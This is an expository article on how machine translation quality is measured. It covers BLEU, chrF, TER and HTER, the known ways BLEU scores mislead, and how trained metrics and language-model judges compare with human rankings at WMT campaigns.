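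The number of references is one of several settings that affect the score. Others include how the program splits the text into words and punctuation marks, known as tokenisation, and whether it treats capital and lowercase letters as different. Post scored a single German-to-English output from ONLINE-B in different ways and got results from 31.2 to 34.2. Many papers didn't report their settings. Post released SacreBLEU to fix this. It handles the reference text itself and prints a line recording the settings, which researchers can publish with the score.

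### chrF

Word n-grams work badly for languages in which a word takes many forms. In Finnish, *talossa* means "in the house" and *talosta* "out of the house". To BLEU these are two unrelated words, although six of their seven letters are the same. In 2015 Maja Popović introduced chrF, which compares runs of characters instead. It combines precision with recall:

chrF = (1 + β²) × P × R ÷ (β² × P + R)

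P is the share of the output's character n-grams that occur in the reference, averaged over lengths from one to six characters. R is the share of the reference's character n-grams that occur in the output, averaged in the same way. β sets the weight of recall. SacreBLEU ignores spaces and uses β = 2, which favours recall. A variant, chrF++, adds single words and word pairs to the character counts.

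On the budget example, Output A gets a chrF of about 86 and Output B about 51. Output B, the paraphrase, does much better than on BLEU because its score doesn't fall to zero, but Output A still scores higher despite its wrong date. Partial credit also means that a system loses little for confusing *talossa* with *talosta*, which is a real mistake.

Researchers tend to prefer chrF for languages with rich word endings and for languages that no neural metric has been trained on. *Leveraging the Cross-Domain & Cross-Linguistic Corpus for Low Resource NMT* (2025) found that for Bhili, a language of western India, chrF++ agreed better with human MQM scores than a version of BLEU that uses word fragments, in every translation direction tested. *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026) used chrF++ as its main metric, partly because COMET and MetricX, two trained metrics, had not been tuned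 on Esperanto. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) used chrF++ alone for Bhojpuri and Maasai and left BLEU out of the ranking for every language, but they warned that chrF++ often agrees poorly with human judges.

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that chrF was among the best metrics at scoring individual segments and outranked trained metrics that had recently done well, which surprised the organisers.

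### Translation edit rate

Translation edit rate, or TER, measures how much someone would have to change the output to turn it into the reference:

TER = number of edits ÷ average number of words in the references

Inserting, deleting or replacing a word counts as one edit, and so does moving a run of words of any length to another place. If there are several references, the program counts the edits needed to match the closest one. A lower TER is better, and 0 means an exact match. Output A needs one replacement, so its TER is 1/8, or 12.5%. Output B needs three edits (moving "on monday" to the end, then replacing "panel" and "passed"), so its TER is 37.5%.

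Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006) tested Translation Edit Rate (TER) on 100 Arabic sentences translated into English by two systems, in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*. They found TER much less sensitive than BLEU to the number of reference translations. When they used one reference instead of four, the average BLEU score fell from 32.2 to 16.8, while TER rose only from 49.6 to 57.0. For single sentences, TER with one reference agreed with human judges about as well as BLEU with four (correlations of 0.390 and 0.391).

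Snover and colleagues also proposed human-targeted TER (HTER), which handles paraphrase properly. A fluent speaker edits the output as little as possible until it reads well and has the right meaning, and the program counts the edits between the original output and the corrected text. HTER is the first measure in this section to rank the correct translation above the wrong one. Output B needs no changes, so it scores 0, while Output A still scores 12.5%.

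| Measure | Output A (wrong date) | Output B (correct paraphrase) | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, smoothed | 84.1 | 27.1 | Higher |
| chrF | 86 | 51 | Higher |
| TER | 12.5% | 37.5% | Lower |
| HTER | 12.5% | 0% | Lower |

In the Arabic test, HTER scores had a correlation of 0.63 with the average of two human judges' scores, while the judges' scores had a correlation of only 0.48 with each other. HTER is slower than BLEU, which was designed to be fast, because editors needed three to seven minutes per sentence. At five minutes per sentence, one person would need about 167 hours to correct 2,000 sentences from a single system. Repeating the evaluation takes less time because only sentences whose translation has changed need new corrections.

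## Where do BLEU scores mislead?

Few researchers had the resources to correct output by hand, as HTER requires, and BLEU became the standard measure of progress. *NLG Evaluation* (2026), a history of how researchers test computer-generated text, reports that by 2010 conferences expected translation papers to include BLEU scores. Human evaluation had become unusual at the main computational linguistics conferences, although WMT continued to use it. Much of the older evidence about commercial services therefore consists of BLEU scores, and researchers have found several ways these can mislead.

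### Many translations, one score

BLEU rewards matching runs of words wherever they occur in the sentence. In *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006) counted the ways to reorder an output without losing a match. They cut the output wherever two neighbouring words do not appear together in any reference. This gives k − b pieces for an output of k words with b matching word pairs, and the pieces can go in any of (k − b)! orders.

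One example is a machine translation about a prisoner on his way to Miami. It had 18 words and punctuation marks, and 10 pairs of neighboring words matched the reference translations. Keeping those pairs together leaves 8 blocks that can go in any order, so 8!, or 40,320, versions score at least as well. One of them begins "which will he was, when taken appeared calm". Some longer sentences had more than 10⁷³ such versions.

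The eight words of the correct paraphrase "on monday the panel passed the new budget" can be arranged in 120 orders that keep its three matching pairs together. One of these, "passed panel the on monday the new budget", is gibberish but has the same smoothed BLEU score as the correct sentence, 27.1. Moving "on monday" to the end of the correct sentence doesn't change its meaning, but it raises the score from 27.1 to 54.1 because "budget on monday" now matches the reference.

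Callison-Burch and colleagues called this a theoretical point, because no real system shuffles its output at random. They also gave two cases in which BLEU and human judges disagreed about real translations.

### Systems of different kinds

The first case came from a 2005 evaluation by NIST, the US standards institute. Two judges scored each sentence from 1 to 5 for adequacy and for fluency. Among the seven Arabic-to-English entries, the judges' top-ranked entry came sixth on BLEU. English speakers had produced it by choosing among machine translations of each Arabic phrase and editing the result.

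In one sentence, the edited entry correctly reported that an Iranian official would "not attend" a conference. The reference had "boycott", so "not attend" added nothing to the entry's BLEU score. The system with the second-best BLEU score left out the boycott but matched about as many n-grams. The judges gave that system's sentence 3 and 2 for adequacy, and the edited entry's 5 and 4.

BLEU accounted for 87% of the variation in adequacy scores among the six fully automatic entries, but 14% when the seventh entry was included. The six were all statistical systems trained on the same texts, and most had been tuned to raise their BLEU scores.

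Callison-Burch and colleagues compared Systran, a commercial rule-based program, with two statistical systems trained on European Parliament proceedings. One of these was trained on only 1/64 of the text, and they chose it because its BLEU score was just above Systran's. Three judges rated each system's English translations of 300 French sentences, and Systran's ratings were far higher than its BLEU score suggested.

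The experiment was small, but it matters when comparing old and new versions of a commercial service. Google changed the kind of system it used when it moved from statistical to neural translation in 2016, and it is doing so again with its current move to Gemini. Comparing BLEU scores across either change could mislead in a way that comparing two similar neural models would not.

### Settings that move the score

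Tokenisation, the way a program splits text into words, affects the BLEU score because it changes what counts as a match. If the program splits "rich-text" into two words, for example, an output that contains it can earn two single-word matches instead of one.

Post took ONLINE-B's output in twelve translation directions at WMT 2017 and scored the same translations with three common ways of splitting the text. The gap between the highest and lowest score averaged 1.0 points, ranging from 0.5 (Russian to English) to 1.8 (German to English).

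No fixed correction can remove the difference, because it varies by language pair. WMT's official tokenisation gave ONLINE-B 1.8 points more than a popular alternative for German to English, but 1.3 points less for English to Russian. Post also looked up the settings behind seven influential papers and could not determine them for four, including the 2016 paper in which Google's researchers introduced their neural system.

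SacreBLEU follows the example of grammatical parsing research, where scientists had shared one scoring program for almost thirty years. Its settings line lists the language pair, test set, number of references, tokenisation, treatment of capital letters, smoothing method and program version. Two scores are comparable only if these lines match. Even the test set's name can be ambiguous, because WMT's 2014 English-to-German test has one version with 2,737 sentences and another with 3,004.

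A standard program can still give odd results on unusual text. *Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses* (2022) gives an example where the output is a series of written labels for signs, such as "GERN1\*". The output scores 25.61 with SacreBLEU's default setting, which splits the labels into smaller parts, but 10.18 without the splitting. Splitting raises the score because asterisks and other fragments match even where the signs are different.

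### Outliers and small gains

Researchers usually defend BLEU by citing its high correlation with human scores. In *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020), Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn showed that a few very bad systems can produce much of that correlation. A single outlier can pull the correlation close to 1, as the wide gap between people and machines did in the IBM test.

"Tangled up in BLEU" (2020) used the systems from WMT's 2019 campaign and their Direct Assessment scores, which are human ratings of translation quality. For each language pair, the paper removed systems whose human scores lay unusually far from the median. For English to German, removing two of 22 systems lowered BLEU's correlation with human scores from 0.97 to 0.81. For English to Kazakh, the correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.58. It fell in ten of the twelve language pairs that had outliers and rose in the other two, with the larger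 rise for Gujarati to English, from 0.83 to 0.97.

The researchers then asked what a difference in BLEU means for two particular systems. They examined 1,362 pairs of systems and checked whether the human scores also differed by more than chance:

- When the BLEU difference was too small to be statistically significant, the judges still found one system better in half of the pairs.
- When it was significant but below 3 points, the judges saw no reliable difference in more than half of the pairs.
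- When it was between 3 and 5 points, about a quarter of the pairs were still of similar quality.

Most papers at the time reported BLEU gains of one or two points. Mathur and colleagues estimated that a gain of that size matched an improvement in human ratings about half the time. Some of the mismatches may be due to errors in the ratings, because Direct Assessment scores are noisy and professional translators later overturned many of the rankings based on them.

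*Navigating the Metrics Maze* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024), a larger study, reached a similar result with other data. It used 6,530 pairs of systems from a private collection of human judgements in 94 languages to calculate how often BLEU and the judges ranked the same system higher. Choosing at random would give 50% agreement.

| BLEU difference | Agreement with judges |
|---|---|
| 0.52 points | 55% |
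| 1.06 points | 65% |
| 1.79 points | 75% |
| 2.34 points | 80% |
| 3.35 points | 85% |

BLEU's agreement with the judges never reached 90%, even for differences as large as 6 points. BLEU also did worse on newer systems, agreeing with the judges on 73.9% of all pairs in evaluations from 2019 to 2021 and 61.3% in those from 2022 and 2023. All the metrics in the study became less accurate, perhaps because the newer systems were closer to each other in quality. Almost none of the systems used large language models, so the figures may differ for services in 2026.

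### References that read like translations

Human translators tend to follow the word order and sentence structure of the source, a style called translationese. When a test set's reference translations are written this way, BLEU gives higher scores to systems that also translate literally.

For *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (2020), Freitag, Grangier and Caswell hired linguists to rewrite the German reference translations of the 1,997 sentences in WMT's 2019 English-to-German test as freely as possible without changing the meaning. One headline said that the bells of St. Martin's were falling silent as churches in Harlem struggled. The ordinary translation kept this order, while one paraphrase began with the churches' problems and ended with the bells.

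They then scored three systems against both kinds of reference. The first had trained only on sentences paired with human translations. The second added a program that rewrites the output to sound more natural. The third had also trained on German text that a machine had translated back into English, which gives a system more natural German to learn from.

| System | Human score (0–100) | BLEU, ordinary reference | BLEU, paraphrased reference |
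|---|---|---|---|
| Translated pairs only | 84.5 | 39.4 | 12.5 |
| With rewriting | 86.1 | 34.6 | 12.7 |
| With back-translated text | 87.8 | 37.9 | 12.9 |

With the ordinary reference, BLEU gave its highest score to the system the judges liked least, but with the paraphrased reference it put all three systems in the right order. Its gaps of 0.2 points are small enough to be due to chance, so the results for the 22 systems entered in that year's campaign are stronger evidence. BLEU and the judges agreed on about 86% of pairs of systems with the ordinary reference and about 90% with the paraphrased one. On the previous year's test, the paraphrases raised agreement from about 88% to about 96%.

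The matching n-grams help explain why. In the output of the system that won the 2019 campaign, the four-word run that most often matched the ordinary reference was ", sagte er ." (", he said."), with 28 matches. Runs that matched the paraphrases, such as "Erdbeben der Stärke 7,5" (7.5 magnitude earthquake), were rarer and carried more meaning.

References that judges rate as more accurate don't always make BLEU better at ranking systems. Judges gave the ordinary reference 85.3 points out of 100 and its paraphrase 81.8, but the paraphrase was more useful for ranking. Scoring against four references, two ordinary and two paraphrased, was only slightly better than using the ordinary one alone. Freitag and colleagues explain that the paraphrases add few matches beyond those the ordinary references provide.

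They also asked whether researchers had thrown away good methods because BLEU scores fell. A commercial service faces the same problem, because switching to a model that words translations more freely can lower its BLEU score even as the translations improve. References are still worth paying for, since Lavie and colleagues concluded from WMT's 2025 campaign that references still help automatic metrics.

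### Why scores and percentages don't carry over

A BLEU score depends so strongly on the reference that it means little by itself. The same output from the winning system of 2019 scored 43.6 against the ordinary reference and 15.1 against the paraphrased one. Test sets also differ in difficulty and in the number of references. Post notes that some Arabic and Chinese test sets had four references per sentence, which pushed scores into the high 40s and made people think systems were very good at these languages.

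BLEU scores are also hard to compare across languages. In 2017, ONLINE-B scored 36.9 from Russian into English and 17.9 from English into Latvian, but this doesn't show that its translations from Russian were twice as good. Latvian, like Finnish, has many word forms that BLEU treats as unrelated. The two tests also used different texts and reference translations.

Percentage gains are even easier to misread, because BLEU doesn't count errors. One repeat test of Google Translate found that its BLEU score had risen by 34%, which doesn't mean that the service made 34% fewer errors. In the budget example, an output with one wrong word scores 68% higher (84.1 instead of 50.0) if that word comes last rather than in the middle.

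The percentage gap between two systems' scores also depends on the reference. Against the ordinary reference, the winning system of 2019 scored 2.8% higher than the system in seventh place (43.6 versus 42.4). Against the paraphrased reference, the same translations gave it a lead of 13.5% (15.1 versus 13.3).

Subtracting a BLEU score from 100 doesn't give an error rate, because 100 is not a realistic target. In the original IBM experiment, even a professional translator scored only 34.7 against four references. If a service goes from 30 to 40.2, its score rises by 34% and its distance from 100 shrinks by 15%, but that doesn't mean it makes 15% fewer errors.

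### Copied scores and missing checks

Researchers have known about most of these problems for years, but many of their papers ignore them. Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021), in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, reviewed 769 papers published at the main computational linguistics conferences from 2010 to 2020. They found that 98.8% reported BLEU, and 74.3% used BLEU with no other metric or human evaluation. In 2019 and 2020, that share was 82.1%. Researchers proposed at least 108 new metrics over the decade, but 89% of them never appeared in another translation paper at these conferences.

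Before 2015, papers rarely compared their BLEU scores with scores copied from earlier papers. By 2019 and 2020, nearly 40% did. These comparisons are unreliable unless both papers calculated BLEU with the same settings. Marie and colleagues processed one Chinese-to-English output in several common ways and got scores from 36.6 to 39.5. In the 2020 campaign that output came from, the first and fifth systems were only 1.0 point apart.

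Statistical significance tests became rarer too. A significance test estimates whether a difference could be due to the particular sentences in the test set. The share of papers that used one peaked at 65% in 2011 and fell sharply after 2016. To show why the tests matter, Marie and colleagues replaced one sentence in a Japanese-to-English output with the same token repeated 10,000 times. The score of the whole test set fell from 25.5 to 18.7.

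The significance test found no reliable difference between the two systems, although most readers would take a gap of 6.8 points as proof that one was much better. The test draws new sets of sentences at random from the original test set. About 37% of these sets leave out the broken sentence, and on those the two systems' outputs are identical.

In 2019 and 2020, 38 papers, or 17.4%, made all four mistakes. They relied on BLEU alone, ran no significance test, copied scores without using SacreBLEU, and compared systems that had used different data. Reviewers are partly to blame. Marie and colleagues cite a conference reviewer who was "rather suspicious" of a paper because it reported another metric and no BLEU scores.

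Ehud Reiter of the University of Aberdeen has long criticised these habits. In *Why do we still use 18-year old BLEU?* (Reiter, 2020), he wondered whether researchers would ever adopt a new metric for an established task. In *NLG evaluation 2025 vs 2015* (Reiter, 2025), he recalls a senior researcher who agreed that the metrics didn't mean much but used them because they made it easy to publish papers and get grants.

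Translation researchers have adopted COMET, a trained metric, as a second standard, but most still use BLEU. *Order in the Evaluation Court* (2026) used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 14,171 papers published between 2020 and 2025. Of the translation papers, 87.4% used BLEU and only 26% included a human evaluation, while 31 papers used a language-model judge.

*Pearmut* (2026) reports a hand-checked count of 108 translation papers from three large conferences in 2025. Of these, 26 had a human evaluation of the translations, 55 needed one but lacked it, and 27 didn't need one. So about a third of the papers that needed a human evaluation had one.

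### What BLEU is still good for

Not all of BLEU's critics want to abolish it. It costs almost nothing once the references exist, anyone can check the calculation, and the same output with the same settings always gets the same score. Scores from language-model judges are harder to reproduce, because the companies behind them can replace the model. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026), a thesis, adds that decades of papers with BLEU scores form a historical record of the field, and that BLEU reliably detects poor translations and large improvements.

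Callison-Burch and colleagues considered BLEU suitable for tracking broad changes to a single system and for comparing systems built in similar ways. The 2024 study by Kocmi and colleagues supports this view. A gain of 2 BLEU points matched the judges' preference about 90% of the time when the two systems were an older and a newer version from the same team, but only about 55% of the time, barely better than chance, when they came from different teams. Two versions of one system tend to phrase things alike, so fewer of the differences between them are harmless changes of wording.

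BLEU is a fair tool for checking whether a minor update to a commercial service's neural model helped, but it doesn't reliably show whether DeepL is better than Google Translate, which is what buyers usually want to know.

*A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (Reiter, 2018) examines 284 correlations between BLEU and human judgements from 34 papers. Reiter used a method from medicine, in which reviewers collect every study that meets fixed criteria. He sorted the correlations by a scale that medical researchers use to decide whether a laboratory measurement can stand in for patients' health. On this scale, a correlation of at least 0.85 is high, and one between 0.70 and 0.85 is medium.

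The correlations between BLEU scores and human judgments were mostly medium or high for whole translation systems, but mostly poor for single texts and for computer-generated text other than translations. They also varied widely between similar tests. For German to English at WMT, the correlation was 0.12 in 2008 and 0.90 in 2013. For English to German, it was −0.43 in 2009, so judges tended to prefer systems with lower BLEU scores. The choice of systems probably explains part of the variation, because some strong rule-based systems took part in the early years and tended to get low BLEU scores.

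Reiter concluded that developers can use BLEU to weed out bad ideas quickly, but that scientists shouldn't use it as their main evidence that a method works. None of the 34 papers had compared BLEU with how well a system served real users. He suspected that commercial providers already had such data, because online companies often test different versions of a service on different people. He asked them to publish how well their results agreed with BLEU, while recognising that the results themselves were commercially confidential.

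## Are the newer automatic metrics better than BLEU?

BLEU gives a correct paraphrase a low score because it only compares strings of words. Newer metrics use neural networks that have learned which words and sentences have similar meanings. The best of them, large language models prompted to judge translations, now match human rankings of translation systems more closely than BLEU does. Trained metrics such as COMET have been less consistent. In WMT's 2025 test they matched human rankings less well than BLEU did, partly because developers had begun to tune translation systems to score well on them.

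### Trained metrics

Two of the simpler neural metrics, BERTScore and YiSi-1, use no human scores. A multilingual language model turns each word into an embedding, a long list of numbers that depends on the surrounding sentence. Words with similar meanings get similar lists. The program matches words in the output with similar words in the reference and adds up their similarities instead of counting exact matches. If the reference has "operation" and a service writes "surgery", BLEU gives the word no credit, while BERTScore gives it most of the credit.

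COMET also learns from human scores. An encoder, the part of a neural network that turns text into embeddings, produces one embedding each for the source, the output and the reference. A small network then turns the three embeddings into one number. During training, developers adjust the networks to make the average of

(predicted score − human score)²

as small as possible over a large set of translations that people have already scored. The 2022 version, which WMT still uses for comparison, learned mainly from Direct Assessment scores collected at WMT from 2017 to 2019.

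MetricX, from Google, works on the same principle but is trained on more kinds of human scores. According to Lavie and colleagues, its developers built the 2025 version from Gemma 3, an open language model with 12 billion parameters. They trained it first on standardised Direct Assessment scores and then on a mixture of Direct Assessment and MQM scores, all from WMT campaigns between 2015 and 2023.

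CometKiwi is COMET's counterpart for quality estimation. It takes only the source and the output, so it can score translations without a human translation to compare against, including those from a live service. xCOMET scores a translation and also marks its likely errors.

The table shows the scores Kocmi and colleagues published for the commercial service ONLINE-B at WMT25. Each metric has its own scale. The metrics in the last two rows are language-model judges.

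| Metric | Input besides the output | Scale | English to Czech | English to Egyptian Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi-XL | Source | About 0 to 1 | 0.612 | 0.627 |
| xCOMET-XL | Source and reference | 0 to 1 | 0.513 | 0.288 |
| MetricX-24 | Source and reference | Predicted MQM points, with a minus sign | −7.4 | −7.1 |
| GEMBA with GPT-4.1 | Source | 0 to 100 | 77.0 | 67.4 |
| GEMBA with Command A | Source | 0 to 100 | 73.1 | 70.4 |

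Only the MetricX score is easy to interpret. A score of −7.4 corresponds to about one major and two minor errors per paragraph-long segment, whereas a COMET score of 0.6 doesn't mean that 60% of the translation is right. The scores also don't show whether ONLINE-B is better at Czech or Arabic, because the metrics disagree. Arabic gets a slightly better score on CometKiwi and MetricX, but Czech does much better on xCOMET.

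### Language-model judges

In 2023 Tom Kocmi and Christian Federmann introduced GEMBA, which prompts a GPT model to score a translation. Later versions prompt the model to list errors and their severity before or instead of giving a score. GEMBA needs no reference translation and no training on human scores. Because language models can give different answers to the same prompt, GEMBA-v2, which Microsoft Translator's team entered at WMT25, scores every segment ten times and combines the results.

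Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, describe a judge that divides the work into three prompts to the same model, GPT-4.1 mini:

- The fluency prompt contains only the translated segment and asks for errors of grammar, spelling, style and so on.
- The accuracy prompt contains the source as well and asks for mistranslations, omissions and additions.
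- The consistency prompt contains the whole translated document and asks whether names and terms stay the same.

The model rates each error from 1 (a slight change of wording) to 4 (a serious distortion of the meaning). The program adds up the ratings and makes the total negative, so a segment with errors rated 2, 1 and 3 scores −6.

In the earlier example, the French says that the doctor has not ruled out an operation. The mistranslation "The doctor has ruled out an operation" is perfect English, so the fluency prompt should return no errors. The accuracy prompt includes the French, so it should return an error rated 4. The clumsy "The doctor not has excluded operation" might get a 2 for word order and a 1 for the missing article. It would then score −3, better than the fluent mistranslation's −4, whereas under MQM it could score worse.

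The judge still gives some odd results. In pilot runs, it marked "um" and "uh" in speech transcripts as errors until Kim and colleagues told it to ignore them. It also ranked translations that people had post-edited first, with an average rank of 1.3 across the language pairs, but ranked translations that people had written from scratch near the middle, at 13.3. Kim and colleagues suggest that the judge may reward polish, or may penalise translators for moving away from the structure of the source. They had no human scores to help them decide between these explanations.

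Language-model judges are more consistent than people, though. In *Hy-MT3*, the Tencent Hunyuan Team (2026) tested its own judge, TransRubric, on 651 translations between English and Chinese. Ten annotators scored each translation once, and their scores had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points out of 100. When TransRubric scored each translation ten times, the average was 3.3 points.

Consistent scores can still be wrong, so the team also checked how often each scorer agreed with a panel of experts on which of two translations was better. TransRubric agreed with the panel on 59.9% of pairs, the average annotator on 54.7% and the best annotator on 61.3%. On such closely matched translations, TransRubric was about as good as a good annotator, and neither was much better than chance.

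### How well they match human rankings

Metrics are usually tested on whether they rank the better of two systems higher. *To Ship or Not to Ship* (Kocmi et al., 2021) compared metrics by pairwise accuracy, the share of system pairs that a metric and human judges rank the same way. COMET did better than BLEU. WMT used the same measure to evaluate metrics from 2021 to 2023, and trained metrics did well. CometKiwi, for example, won the 2022 quality estimation task.

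Lavie and colleagues got a different result at WMT25, where they tested 48 metrics and judges against WMT's human scores. The table shows a selection, averaged over the 14 language pairs that had references. The first column is pairwise accuracy for whole systems. The second is how often the metric ranked two translations of the same segment in the same order as the human judge, or correctly called a tie.

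| Metric | Type | Systems | Segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Language-model judge | 84.9% | 48.9% |
| Claude 4 | Language-model judge | 83.9% | 35.2% |
| GEMBA-v2 | Language-model judge | 81.5% | 53.3% |
| YiSi-1 | Embedding comparison | 79.5% | 55.8% |
| chrF | Character n-grams | 78.3% | 55.4% |
| BLEU | Word n-grams | 76.7% | 54.3% |
| MetricX-25 | Trained | 70.5% | 53.0% |
| COMET-22 | Trained | 70.1% | 53.9% |
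| CometKiwi-22 | Trained, no reference | 51.5% | 48.4% |
| Sentinel-src | Control | 47.6% | 19.3% |

Sentinel-src is a deliberately useless metric. It scores only how difficult the source looks, without receiving the translation, so every system gets the same score. Its 47.6% is roughly what guessing achieves. CometKiwi, the 2022 winner, was barely better.

GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 did much better than BLEU at judging whole systems but worse at judging single segments. Small language models were poor at both. The 7-billion-parameter Mistral model chose the better system in only 50.7% of pairs. The best metric overall, TASER-Ref, used a reference translation and OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, and reached 84.6% for systems and 54.9% for segments.

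The test was unusually hard, with difficult texts, whole paragraphs as segments and several languages that were new to WMT. Researchers have mostly checked trained metrics on single sentences, so paragraphs may have put COMET at a disadvantage. For speech, metrics receive an automatic transcript as the source, so a system that works from the audio can lose points for correctly translating a word that is wrong in the transcript.

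The quality of the references also mattered. In three language pairs, human judges had ranked the reference translations in the middle or lower. BLEU, chrF and YiSi-1 agreed with human judges less in these pairs than in the pairs with excellent references, by about 0.15 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. COMET's agreement was only 0.04 lower, because it also uses the source text and so depends less on a good reference.

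WMT26 (2026) repeated the exercise with contrastive ESA scores as the yardstick. Its organisers asked participants to give priority to eight of the 21 language pairs. The references were post-edited machine translations or texts that a program had assembled or selected, rather than fresh human translations. The *Hy-MT3* report reproduces the official results for the eight pairs:

| Metric | Segments | Systems | Average |
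|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (judge) | 0.736 | 0.924 | 0.830 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (judge) | 0.735 | 0.920 | 0.828 |
| chrF | 0.601 | 0.890 | 0.746 |
| COMET-22 | 0.610 | 0.862 | 0.736 |
| BLEU on word fragments | 0.566 | 0.885 | 0.725 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (judge) | 0.510 | 0.884 | 0.697 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.540 | 0.822 | 0.681 |
| CometKiwi-22 | 0.426 | 0.724 | 0.575 |

The segment column uses a new measure of how closely the gap between two translations' metric scores follows the gap between their human scores, so it can't be compared with the 2025 column. The systems column is a softer version of pairwise accuracy that also accounts for how certain each ranking is.

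The strongest judges now lead for both segments and whole systems. Their advantage over chrF is largest for segments and small for systems, at 0.924 against chrF's 0.890. COMET-22 is again behind chrF for systems, though slightly ahead for segments.

The underlying model seems to matter more than the prompt. TransRubric gives Gemini 3.6 Flash detailed instructions on error types. Tencent's team reports that it averaged 0.832, compared with 0.830 for the official entry that used the same model. The judge based on the older Llama 3.3 did worse than chrF.

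Large commercial models may not be necessary to evaluate translations. The organisers' report on the 2026 task, listed in Machine Translate's *WMT26* programme, has the subtitle "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues found in *CompactQE* that open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters agreed with human rankings of systems better than trained metrics did. Open models are also useful for repeating a measurement years later, because a downloaded model stays the same.

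### How big a difference counts

Most readers don't know how to interpret a gain of 0.01 in COMET, so Lavie and colleagues used the WMT25 data to calculate two thresholds for each metric. One is the gap in metric scores between two systems that has an 80% chance of being statistically significant. The other is the gap that has an 80% chance of matching a significant difference in the human scores.

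| Metric | Significant on the metric | Matched by human scores |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.87 | 3.0 |
| chrF | 0.66 | 2.8 |
| COMET-22 | 0.0041 | 0.017 |
| CometKiwi-22 | 0.0046 | 0.048 |
| GEMBA-v2 | 0.71 | 2.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.5 | 6.1 |

If a new release of a service raised its COMET score from 0.840 to 0.850, the gain of 0.010 would probably pass a significance test, since it is more than twice the threshold of 0.0041. But it is well short of the 0.017 at which human judges would probably notice a difference. For CometKiwi, the gain that judges would probably notice is ten times the gain that would probably pass a significance test. A significance test on a metric shows only that the score would probably rise again on similar texts.

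Thresholds don't carry over between versions of a metric. One WMT25 entry, rankedCOMET, rescaled COMET-22's scores by rank within each language pair. Its threshold for matching human scores was 0.057, compared with 0.017 for COMET-22. Two other entries used the same model, Qwen 3, but scored errors differently, and their thresholds were 1.9 and 7.4 points.

### What happens when developers tune for a metric

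The clearest failure of the automatic metrics at WMT25 involved Shy-hunyuan-MT, Tencent's 7-billion-parameter translation model. According to Kocmi and colleagues, it came first in the automatic ranking for every language pair but one, yet human judges placed it considerably lower than the best systems. In the human evaluation, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model from Google, beat the other systems in 14 language pairs. Shy-hunyuan-MT was still good for its size, and was in the top group of small open models in ten language pairs.

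The organisers had tried to prevent this. Their automatic ranking averaged five metrics, after putting them on a common scale, so that no single one could decide the result. Three of the five were trained metrics, however, and trained metrics tend to agree with each other. The scores for English to Egyptian Arabic show the effect:

| Metric | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi-XL (trained) | 0.658 | 0.552 |
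| xCOMET-XL (trained) | 0.388 | 0.267 |
| MetricX-24 (trained) | −5.7 | −7.6 |
| GEMBA with GPT-4.1 (judge) | 75.0 | 84.5 |
| GEMBA with Command A (judge) | 76.3 | 79.5 |

All three trained metrics ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT above Gemini, but both language-model judges ranked Gemini higher. In the combined ranking, Shy-hunyuan-MT came first and Gemini eighth. Such a split between types of metric is a useful warning sign that a tester can see without paying human judges.

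Developers can tune a system to a metric in two ways. During training, they can use the metric as a reward, so the model learns to produce translations that score well. After training, they can have the model write many candidate translations of each segment and use a metric to choose one. They may pick the candidate with the highest quality estimation score, or they may use minimum Bayes risk decoding, which scores each candidate using the others as references and keeps the one with the best average.

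Both methods can produce better translations, but they also exploit the metric's errors. Suppose a model writes 100 candidate translations of equal quality, and the metric's errors are random with a standard deviation of 5 points. The largest of 100 random values is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring candidate will score about 12.5 points above average even though it is no better than the others. A different metric trained on the same human scores will probably make some of the same errors, so it will also rate that candidate too highly.

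Lavie and colleagues tested how much this had distorted the 2025 results by recalculating the figures using only general-purpose language models and public translation services, which are unlikely to be tuned to a metric. COMET-22's agreement with human judges rose from 0.709 to 0.770, and MetricX-25's from 0.711 to 0.756. BLEU stayed at 0.77, and GPT-4.1 fell slightly from 0.849 to 0.840. So tuning explains why COMET did worse than BLEU, but without the tuned systems COMET only matched BLEU. Lavie and colleagues advise developers not to evaluate a system with any metric used to train it.

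Tuning to metrics matters for commercial services even if their owners don't do it, because WMT25 used its automatic ranking to decide which systems people would judge. ONLINE-B came 17th for English to Czech, behind several tuned systems, and got no human scores in that direction. Systems can be tuned to language-model judges too, and Kocmi and colleagues note that some participants had used GEMBA itself as a reward.

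Easy test sets make the problem worse. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report from the Canadian AI company Cohere, describes a human evaluation of one strong system on WMT's 2024 and 2026 test sets. In widely used languages, the system made very few errors on the 2024 set. The report argues that when real errors are this rare, differences in xCOMET scores mostly reflect which words the metric favours.

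### Wrong languages and rare languages

Some systems at WMT25 translated into the wrong language or script. They produced Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, a mixture of languages instead of Bhojpuri, and Serbian in Latin letters instead of Cyrillic. The automatic ranking did not flag these errors, and the systems advanced to the human evaluation, where many of their translations scored below 10 out of 100.

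Lavie and colleagues then tested how well each metric could identify these catastrophic translations. They used the F1 score, which is high only if a metric catches most of the bad translations and raises few false alarms. They chose the cut-off that gave each metric its best score, so the results are somewhat inflated.

| Scorer | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human judge | 98% | 78% | 86% |
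| Claude 4 | 77% | 61% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84% | 39% | 74% |
| CometKiwi-22 | 84% | 58% | 55% |
| MetricX-25 | 77% | 37% | 49% |
| COMET-22 | 79% | 30% | 42% |
| GEMBA-v2 | 76% | 25% | 29% |
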